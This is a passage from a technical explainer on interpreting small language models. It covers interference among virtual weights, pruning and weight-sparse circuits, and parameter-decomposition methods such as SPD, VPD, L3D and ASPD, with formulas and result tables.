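| Earlier input to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The direct connections from inputs to next-token scores show why interference is hard to avoid. All 21 million of them pass through the same 256 dimensions, so changing one number in the representation of the token "IN" changes that token's connections to all 4,096 possible next tokens.

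In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The top-scoring continuation is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the neurons. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. Other paths outweigh many large connections in this way, so those connections barely affect the prediction.

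### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predictions would move, in nats of KL divergence, if the weight were zero. For a direct connection of size w to a next-token score, it is

½ · w² · (average of s²·p·(1 − p)),

where s is the strength of the source (1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise) and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The formula has the same form as the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, with the curvature taken from the Fisher matrix.

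If a token appears at one position in 1,000 and has a connection of size 3 to a continuation with a probability of 0.3, the connection's effectiveness is ½ · 9 · 0.001 · 0.21 ≈ 0.00095 nats. A connection of size 5 from the same token to a continuation with a probability of one in a million is about 75,000 times less effective.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is deleted. If a connection adds w to the score of a token with probability p, deleting it changes the loss at that position by

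ln(1 − p·(1 − e^(−w))),

plus w if that token really came next. With w = 1 and p = 0.2, deletion raises the loss by 0.865 nats where the token comes next and lowers it by 0.135 nats where it doesn't. The connection is therefore helpful on average only if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time.

Ranking the direct connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves the harmful connection to "utions" from the top of the list to far down it. The connections to "T" and "E", which often follow "IN" in capitalized text, rise to the top two places.

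A feature's largest connections are sometimes helpful. Those from a feature for Chinese text, for example, lead to the right punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. But the largest connections from a feature for the ends of French and other European words are ineffective or harmful, because they lead to tokens in Arabic script.

A connection can also look important even though another one cancels it. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. A second set of position inputs reaches the feature through attention and offsets the first almost exactly, so together they add a roughly constant amount, as 5x and −5x do in the earlier example.

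### How many of the connections are useful

The earlier pruning results for this model, such as deleting 70% of the connections while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats, came from deleting the least effective virtual weights first. Deleting the smallest first did far more damage at every pruning level. The model did much worse when only the most effective 1% of virtual weights were left, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

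To estimate how many virtual weights improve predictions, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen ones over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful and 12.7% were dead. Many of the rest were harmful, but most weights have such small effects that it is hard to be sure whether they help or harm. Tens of percent were helpful to a statistically significant degree.

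The useful effects are much more concentrated than these shares suggest. The total benefit from the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. The second figure is close to the pruning result, in which the model kept 98.6% of its 4.94-nat loss advantage over a uniform guess with 15% of its virtual weights.

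There is still no natural dividing line. The weights with the largest effects are nearly all helpful, and the most helpful weight of each kind has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Among weights with smaller effects, helpful and harmful ones are mixed. Very small effects can't simply be ignored, because there are so many of them. If the model's entire advantage over guessing were spread evenly over all the virtual weights, each would account for only 0.000000015 nats.

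These shares do not apply to the model's 2.9 million original weights. Each original weight contributes to thousands of virtual weights, some useful and some not. Turner and colleagues note that no edit to the original weights deletes only one virtual weight. A model may therefore need nearly all of its original weights even if 70% of its virtual weights do almost nothing.

### Whether the units are the obstacle

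Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of connections that people could read. But 2.43% of the 331 million connections remained, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the size of the original model. They doubt that a better way of scoring connections would help much and suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units to analyze.

The choice of units can greatly change how many connections are needed to describe the same behavior. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each promote 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this token by token takes a million virtual weights, all of them useful. Adding one unit that means "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000 connections, 1,000 into the unit and 1,000 out of it. If much of the model's behavior follows such general rules, better units would make its connections far sparser.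 Turner and colleagues have not found such units, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

Other researchers argue that a network's own neurons are better units of analysis than many people assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known image network (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026).

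Neurons that are individually clear can still be numerous. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each position, and the loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

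Interference would also remain if the neurons were easy to interpret. The connection from "IN" to "utions" passes through no neurons and arises because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions.

The exact percentages may not hold for larger models. Turner and colleagues' model has one layer, and its loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens. They also trained it without weight decay, which most language models use. Weight decay could change how much of the overlap is harmful.

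### When overlap helps

In the example with five features, the connection of 0.31 between neighbors helps when both are present. Each then has an output of 1 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 1, which is correct, whereas without the connection it would be 0.69. If neighboring features often occur together and the others never do, the overlap improves the network's output.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks exploit this. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, and trained networks to compress these records and reconstruct them. The networks had the same form as Olah and colleagues' first toy model, but the features were correlated as real words are.

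The network gave similar directions to words that often occur together. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled out.

This arrangement needs smaller weights, so weight decay encourages it. Suppose two features always occur together. If each has its own dimension, each needs a weight of 1, and the squared weights add up to 2. They could instead share one dimension with weights of 0.71 each. When both are present, each output still reaches 1, with 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, but the sum of the squared weights falls from 2 to 1.

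The experiments fit this explanation. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had to compress all 10,000 words into 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they strengthened again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

Overlap alone therefore doesn't make a connection useless. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" isn't interference, because deleting it would hurt the model's performance. But its usefulness depends on the data. In text where the two words rarely appear together, the same connection would cause errors.

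These networks only reconstruct their inputs, so they do not show how much of the overlap in a language model is helpful. However, they give a reason to expect that share to be different in models trained with weight decay.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to prevent most connections from forming. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They lowered the share they kept gradually, until in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, this guarantees sparse connections without interference, provided that the model's own neurons and channels count as the features.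 (A channel is one position in the model's internal lists of numbers.)

Gao and colleagues then searched each model for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could perform a given task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, while everything else stayed at its average value. Across 20 tasks, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections in a sparse model as in an ordinary model with the same loss.

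The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double quotes from single ones. An attention head later finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from it, which determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so 32 play no part in this task, though they may matter elsewhere.

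A circuit for closing nested lists measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability all made the predicted mistake.

The denser weights of ordinary models evidently contribute to performance, even if they are harder to interpret. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and making a model sparser at a fixed total size raises its loss. The success of models with only one nonzero weight in 1,000 therefore does not show that the other 999 are noise in an ordinary model.

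### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit that performs a task may not work the way the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the extraction method also found circuits that the model did not use.

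In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but would complete the same sentence with "when" if it was about Rita. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but the search built a new mechanism from existing neurons and channels that applied it with over 95% accuracy. The mechanism needed about 30 of them, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

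Some parts also functioned differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. In the full model, one attention head picked out the name in the sentence, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because the surviving channels responded to nothing but names. Elsewhere, a channel distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

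Such circuits can fail where the model succeeds. Drori extracted circuits for sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. The examples used for the search always had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. In 77 of 100 runs, the search found a circuit that did the task well. Many of these circuits used the wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

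Normalization explains part of the problem. Deleting components makes the model's internal numbers smaller, and the final normalization step scales them back up, which exaggerates whatever is left. When Drori kept the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger, but not always more faithful. A comment on Drori's post suggests that a search can also cause the problem by deleting several important parts whose effects happen to cancel.

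These results are evidence against the extraction method but provide little evidence about sparse training. Drori also set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 neurons and channels even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

### Describing single weights

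In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters. They considered all the text a model normally handles instead of choosing a task in advance.

Researchers deleted one weight at a time and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each intended to pick out the positions where the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

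Two tests check each description. Deleting a weight everywhere might raise the loss by 0.0004 nats, for example. Restoring the weight only at the positions described should undo nearly all of that increase, and restoring it only at the other positions should undo almost none. For a description to pass, the first restoration had to undo at least 75% of the increase and the second at most 25%. The description also could not cover more than half of all positions.

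Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the models' neuron layers, and the table gives the percentage of them with a description that passed. The strictest test required a description to pass reliably on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
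| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarize the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, between the results of the two tests on new text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for ordinary ones, matching the middle column. The strictest test widens the gap between the two kinds of model because most of the descriptions for ordinary models had worked only by chance on a particular sample.

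A weight without a description may still have a function. One weight in the circuit for closing strings matters only inside an open string. The best description based on the current token alone failed completely for this weight, but descriptions that could also use the eight preceding tokens passed easily. Even these would fail for weights whose role depends on meaning or on text further back. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it does.

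However, some of the surviving weights seem to have little effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speaking, such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, they could analyze the 20 with the largest effects, including six that respond to verbs of speaking and three that suppress the neuron on verbs of thinking. Deleting any one of the other 66 had an effect too small to measure on their sample of stories, even though training had already set about 98% of the model's weights to zero.

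## How parameter decomposition divides weights into mechanisms and a remainder

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted weights one at a time, which treats the single weight as the unit to explain. But a mechanism may use many weights, and one weight may serve several mechanisms. Parameter decomposition instead writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, each of which should ideally carry out one mechanism. Because the parts must add up to the original weights, they must also include any weights that do nothing.

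### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues ask four things of a decomposition:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of the parts on any one input.
- Removing the other parts on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The parts must sum to the network's weights so that they describe this particular network, since a different network could produce the same outputs in another way. Each part must also be simple, which rules out the trivial answer of treating the whole network as a single part.

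The rule about combinations is meant to exclude decompositions that amount to a lookup table of the training data. For example, someone could make up a small set of weights for each training text that gives the right output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. One last part, never marked as needed, would equal the original weights minus all the made-up ones. These parts would add up to the network's weights, and each text would need only one of them, but they would contain no information about how the network works. This decomposition fails only the rule about combinations, because switching on some of the unneeded parts alongside the needed one would ruin the output.

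In this example, the last part makes the total equal the original weights, whatever the other parts contain. A remainder that is never needed can therefore contain almost anything undetected, unless the method also tests the network with only part of the remainder present.

### From attributions to worst-case tests

A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a single combination of weights would still store the fact, and that removing that combination should change nothing on inputs where the fact isn't needed. They introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to find such combinations.

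In APD, every part has as many weights as the whole network. For each input, the method uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each part matters. It then adds up the k highest-scoring parts and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. A second loss trains all the parts to add up to the original weights, and a third trains the selected parts to be simple.

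APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that holds its features in superposition. However, storing a hundred parts takes a hundred times the network's memory, the user has to guess k in advance, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of what a part does. For each input, APD tests the network only with all unselected parts removed. It also penalizes complexity only in the parts it selects, so a part that never ranks among the top k can absorb leftover weights without penalty.

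*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of the APD method. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A small trained network gives each subcomponent a causal importance, a score from 0 to 1 for whether it is needed to process the current input. SPD then shrinks the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts and trains the result to match the original network's output, sampling many combinations of shrunken subcomponents over many training steps. SPD found the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones.

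In an early application to a real language model, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's. Only 96 subcomponents were active, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. This is little evidence about noise, because two sentences exercise very little of what a language model can do. They also warn that when so few subcomponents are needed for the data, training can use the idle ones to build a smaller circuit that the original model never had. To discourage this, they altered only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the altered layers had to keep working with the original ones.

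Their count has another limitation. An attention head whose query and key matrices have no active subcomponents may still be useful, because it attends equally to every position and computes an average.

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method used on the 67-million-weight model discussed throughout these sections. It adds a search for the combinations of subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, because random removals seldom find them. It also penalizes subcomponents that are needed too often and puts the leftover weights in a separate part.

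### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ,

where each U_c·V_cᵀ is a subcomponent with input direction V_c and output direction U_c. The remainder, Δ, is defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out,

Δ = W − Σ U_c·V_cᵀ,

so the parts always add up exactly.

Unlike the pieces of a singular value decomposition, subcomponents need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. This matters when features overlap, as in the earlier toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its matrix has only two singular values, but a decomposition into mechanisms should have five subcomponents, one for each feature.

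A separate network predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every position in the text. It receives the inputs to all the decomposed matrices and can use information from both earlier and later positions. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it analyzes. Identifying the few subcomponents that are needed therefore depends on a large network that is itself unexplained.

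The importance sets how far VPD may shrink a subcomponent. Each one gets a mask, a number that multiplies it:

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. VPD then runs the model with the masked matrices

W′ = Σ m_c·U_c·V_cᵀ + m_Δ·Δ,

using different masks at each position. When every r is 1, this is exactly the original model.

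VPD fixes Δ's importance at zero on every input instead of predicting it, so Δ's mask can always take any value from 0 to 1. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have a high rank, so it could contain complicated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues want to make sure that it contains none that affect the output.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses. This table gives each one's multiplier and its contribution to the total at the end of training:

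| Loss | What it penalizes | Multiplier | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model when a search picks r to do the most damage | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence when r is random | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Importance | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 | 0.22, with the next row |
| Frequency | subcomponents that are important at many positions | 0.0001 | – |
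| Size of Δ | the mean square of Δ's entries | 10,000,000 | 24.0 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the penalty for an importance of 0.5 is a quarter of the penalty for an importance of 1, which makes the early stages easier to optimize. At p = 0.4, it is 76%, so leaving a subcomponent half important does little to reduce the penalty.

The frequency loss separates mechanisms that happen to share a rank-one matrix, because it grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is used. A subcomponent that is fully important at 100 positions in a batch of text adds 100·log₂(101) ≈ 666 to the loss, while two that are each fully important at 50 positions add 2·50·log₂(51) ≈ 567 in total. Splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs at different positions therefore lowers the loss.

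### Two places for unused weight

Weight that the model never needs can go into Δ or into "dead" subcomponents, whose importance is practically zero on all inputs. VPD penalizes the size of every entry of Δ, and that penalty makes up 24.0 of the final total loss of 24.6. It doesn't penalize the size of dead subcomponents, because the importance and frequency losses depend only on g. The total loss therefore strongly favors moving unused weight out of Δ and into dead subcomponents, so a small Δ is not evidence that a model has little unused weight.

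Unused weight can also end up in subcomponents that the model does need. Take a neuron that computes

3x₁ + 0.5x₂,

where x₂ is zero on every input in the data. The weight of 0.5 never does anything. VPD could leave it in Δ, give it a dead subcomponent of its own, or keep it in the neuron's one useful subcomponent, with V = (3, 0.5). The model's outputs on the data are the same in all three cases, whatever the masks. The penalty on Δ rules out leaving it there, but nothing in the losses clearly favors one of the other two.

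Conversely, a dead subcomponent may contain a working mechanism. In the earlier example of two redundant paths, min(1, a + b), VPD can set the importance of a to 1 and that of b to 0, which would make path b dead even though it is a working backup. The output is then correct for every permitted mask, and the importance loss is lower than if both paths counted as important.

### The decomposition of a small language model

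Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 matrices, six in each of the model's four layers. These matrices contain about 28 million weights. They did not decompose the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers and back, which contains the other 39 million or so, so the results cover less than half of the model's weights.

A subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million. The table also shows the summed full rank of each layer's matrices, which is the number of singular values they can have. The smaller dimension of each of the 24 matrices is 768, so the total is 24 × 768 = 18,432.

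| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Summed full rank | Needed per position (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 4,608 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 4,608 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 4,608 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 4,608 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 18,432 | 205.0 |

About 74% of the subcomponents are dead, but this share depends on how many the researchers supplied. When they ran VPD with half, twice and four times as many, the number alive stayed about the same, so supplying enough subcomponents would bring the dead share arbitrarily close to 100%.

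The number of live subcomponents is 54% of the summed full rank. This doesn't imply that the other 46% of the model's directions are noise, mainly because rank counts independent directions, while subcomponents can overlap. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, a perfect decomposition would have five live subcomponents for a rank of two. Even a matrix with some useless directions could have a ratio above 100%.

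The ratio also doesn't measure storage. A subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a matrix that leads into or out of the neurons. The 9,972 live subcomponents therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. So the decomposition may be larger than the matrices it describes, even though it has only 54% as many live subcomponents as their summed rank.

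The count also depends on the cutoff. When comparing runs with different numbers of subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues instead counted those that activate at least once in a million tokens, and found 6,500 to 7,000. A subcomponent whose average importance is above one in a million must be important at least that often, so this second count should be larger than the first. It is smaller, presumably because it uses a higher threshold for activation or covers fewer matrices.

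The number of live subcomponents limits how much of a matrix's rank they can supply, because a sum of n rank-one matrices has a rank of at most n. The query matrix in layer 1 has 15 live subcomponents. If it has its full rank of 768, as trained matrices nearly always do, Δ and the dead subcomponents must supply at least 753 of those dimensions. By the same reasoning, they must supply at least 720 in the same layer's key matrix, which has 48 live subcomponents. VPD therefore treats the great majority of directions in these matrices as never needed, but those directions could make up a small or a large share of each matrix's squared size.

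### How much the remainder holds

At the end of training, the mean square of Δ's entries was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so a typical entry had a magnitude of about 0.0015. Language models often start training with weights of about 0.02. If the model's weights are still around that size, the mean square of Δ's entries is about 0.6% of the weights' mean square.

Part of Δ may exist only because Bushnaq and colleagues gave each query and key matrix 512 subcomponents, fewer than its 768 dimensions. Even if training used all 512 perfectly, a full-rank matrix would leave at least 256 dimensions to Δ. In a random square matrix, the smallest third of the singular values accounts for about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm, so this shortage alone could produce a noticeable remainder.

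Δ is small, but it affects the model's predictions. The next table shows the loss for various masks, all without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
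| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Dropping Δ raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, which is equivalent to losing about 18% of the training computation. The loss falls so slowly late in training that the last 9 billion of the model's roughly 52 billion training tokens lowered it by only about 0.01 nats. Dropping Δ does only slight damage by the standards of pruning, but it should have done none, because Δ was supposed to be irrelevant on every input.

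Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats, about as much as LLaMA-7B's loss rose when Wanda removed half its weights. The parts that VPD classifies as unneeded therefore matter when they are all removed together, and the average of 205 needed subcomponents describes the model only to within 0.23 nats of loss.

VPD could easily have scored better on this test if it had been trained with the masks the test uses. Bushnaq and colleagues left them out because a decomposition trained with them can learn to reproduce the output almost perfectly without capturing more of what the original model does. The 0.23 nats is therefore more informative than a lower figure from a method trained on the same test.

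The effect on individual predictions is larger than the loss suggests. With random masks on random selections of the 24 matrices, the KL divergence from the original model averaged 0.24 nats. Under Felicio's rule, the model's top choice would change at 6% to 28% of positions, but the rule is for small alterations and may not hold well for one this large.

None of these masks removes only the dead subcomponents. The "All subcomponents" mask keeps them. The masks that select subcomponents by importance remove them, but at each position they also remove thousands of live ones that are used at other positions. Bushnaq and colleagues' summary of the decomposition gives the number of dead subcomponents, but not how much weight they hold or how deleting only them would affect the model's performance.

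Researchers could calculate both from the public saved decomposition. For each matrix, they could add up all the dead subcomponents and compare the squared size of the sum with that of the original matrix. Adding up the subcomponents' separate sizes would be misleading, because two large dead subcomponents can cancel each other. Researchers could then run the model on ordinary text with that sum and Δ both removed to see what the weights that VPD never marks as important contribute.

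### Explaining the slopes instead of the weights

A method doesn't need to store unused weights if its parts don't have to add up to the full set of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) took this approach with L3D, the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D compares the network's output on one input with its output on another, chosen at random, and calculates the gradient of the difference, which is its slope with respect to each weight. It then looks for a set of directions in the space of weights that lets it reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs from only a few of them.

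If moving the weights in some direction never changes any output, no gradient has a component in that direction, and L3D can ignore it. Take the earlier network that computes o·v·x with o = 2 and v = 3. The slopes with respect to o and v are proportional to 3 and 2 on every input, so one direction, (3, 2), accounts for all of them. The perpendicular direction, (2, −3), is flat and gets no part at all. The weights themselves lie partly along it, since

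(2, 3) = 12/13·(3, 2) − 5/13·(2, −3).

The flat piece makes up 15% of the squared size of the weights. APD, SPD and VPD would have to put it somewhere.

But that 15% isn't noise, because removing it entirely leaves o ≈ 2.77 and v ≈ 1.85, whose product is 5.1 instead of 6. The direction is flat only for small changes, which are the only ones L3D accounts for. L3D can also miss working mechanisms completely. In min(1, a + b), the two paths add up to 2 when x is 1, so a small change to either one has no effect on the output. L3D would find no mechanism there, although the network needs at least one of the paths.

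For L3D, the unexplained part is the error in reconstructing the gradients. This error was 19% for a toy network with five features in two dimensions, 6.4% for a somewhat larger one, and 32% for a network that squares its inputs. Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, using 100 directions. The error was 40%, although most directions seemed to correspond to something recognizable, such as a phrase or a point of grammar. In one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the directions were dead.

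Chrisman and colleagues used nearly the same settings throughout and expect better settings to lower these errors. They also suggest studying the errors to learn what kinds of mechanism the method misses. Unlike Δ, a 40% error can't be unused weight, because it reflects the method's failure to fully explain slopes that affect the output.

### Explaining what each matrix outputs

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed another alternative in September 2026. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) also uses rank-one parts, but trains them to reproduce a matrix's output on the inputs it really receives:

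Wx ≈ Σ g_c·u_c·(v_cᵀx),

where each g_c is 0 or 1. A part switches on when a matching feature is present in the model's internal lists of numbers, and the method learns the features and the parts together. ASPD drops the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that the model can do without the unneeded ones in any combination. What it leaves unexplained is an error in the matrix's output. As in activation-aware compression, directions that no real input takes simply don't count.

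Cao and colleagues tested the two dropped requirements by adding them to a simpler relative of ASPD. They measured each part's coherence by having a language model pick the odd one out of five text examples, where guessing would score 0.20. On a matrix from Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the parts also had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 when Qwen3-8B had to tolerate random removals. The first drop may have occurred because parts become harder to interpret when they also have to absorb weights that do nothing on real text. In VPD, adding or removing these requirements had mixed effects.

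ASPD's parts were also more coherent than VPD's. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models with both methods:

| Model | ASPD score | VPD score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Its settings may be part of the reason. Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning several of them for each new model, while Cao and colleagues used the same multipliers for VPD's losses on all three models. However, automatically adjusting the penalty on importance didn't help.

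Many sets of parts could reproduce the same outputs, so a coherent part may not belong to the original matrix's mechanism. Cao and colleagues therefore subtracted selected parts from the real weights and measured how well the change was confined to the target feature. On Qwen3-8B, removing ASPD's parts for one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random parts, while removing VPD's was slightly less targeted than removing random parts. Even so, only about 5% of the total change in the features fell on the intended one.

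That test also covers only positions where the intended feature is active. Subtracting u_c·v_cᵀ from a matrix changes its output wherever the input has a component along v_c, including positions where ASPD had switched the part off. Unlike VPD, ASPD does not train its parts so that removing them at such positions does little harm, so these edits could have larger side effects on the rest of the text than the test shows.

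## Whether the remainder is really noise

A decomposition's label of "unneeded" for some weights is only as reliable as the test behind it. In VPD, the weights labeled unneeded on a given input are the remainder Δ, the dead subcomponents, and the thousands of live subcomponents that only other inputs use. Shrinking these weights by random amounts moderately damages the model's predictions, but shrinking the worst combination of them ruins the predictions. Either the search for the worst combination selects many tiny effects that add up, or VPD has discarded parts that the model really uses.

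### How harmless effects add up

Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Most of these contributions cancel, so their total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. But if someone removes only the negative ones, the roughly 5,000 positive ones add up to about 5.

| Circuits left in place | Typical size of their total |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.1 |
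| A random half | 0.07 |
| All, each at a random strength from 0 to 1 | 0.06 |
| Only those that contribute 0.001 | 5 |

Random strengths would practically never produce a total of 5, which is more than 150 standard deviations from the usual result. This is why stochastic and adversarial ablation can give such different results. Stochastic ablation draws the masks at random and measures the typical damage. Adversarial ablation calculates whether raising or lowering each mask would increase the KL divergence from the original model. It then moves every mask slightly in the direction that increases the divergence, keeps it within its permitted range, and repeats.

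VPD's training already includes a search of this kind. To test the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues ran fresh searches of different lengths:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks, the divergence was only 0.24 nats. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge from the original by at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model therefore did far worse than uniform guessing. It gave almost no probability to tokens to which the original assigned high probability.

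### Why full robustness asks too much

Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic flaws, where one choice of masks changes the output on many inputs. They don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible search. In theoretical models of superposition, a network has more circuits than neurons, and each circuit that an input doesn't use adds a little interference. They would like to count these circuits as unneeded, even though an unrestricted search could always make them matter, as in the example.

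Their remedy is to make the search use the same masks for every text in a batch. Suppose the sign of each circuit in the example varies independently from text to text. A search that picks circuits for one text can reach a total of 5. If it has to pick one set of circuits for 128 texts, it can push their outputs in the same direction by an average of at most about 0.35.

Training uses a version of this restriction that takes less compute. Each slot in the batch, such as the tenth position of the third text, keeps its masks from one batch to the next. Each batch puts a new text in the slot, so masks that suit only one text are of little use in the search.

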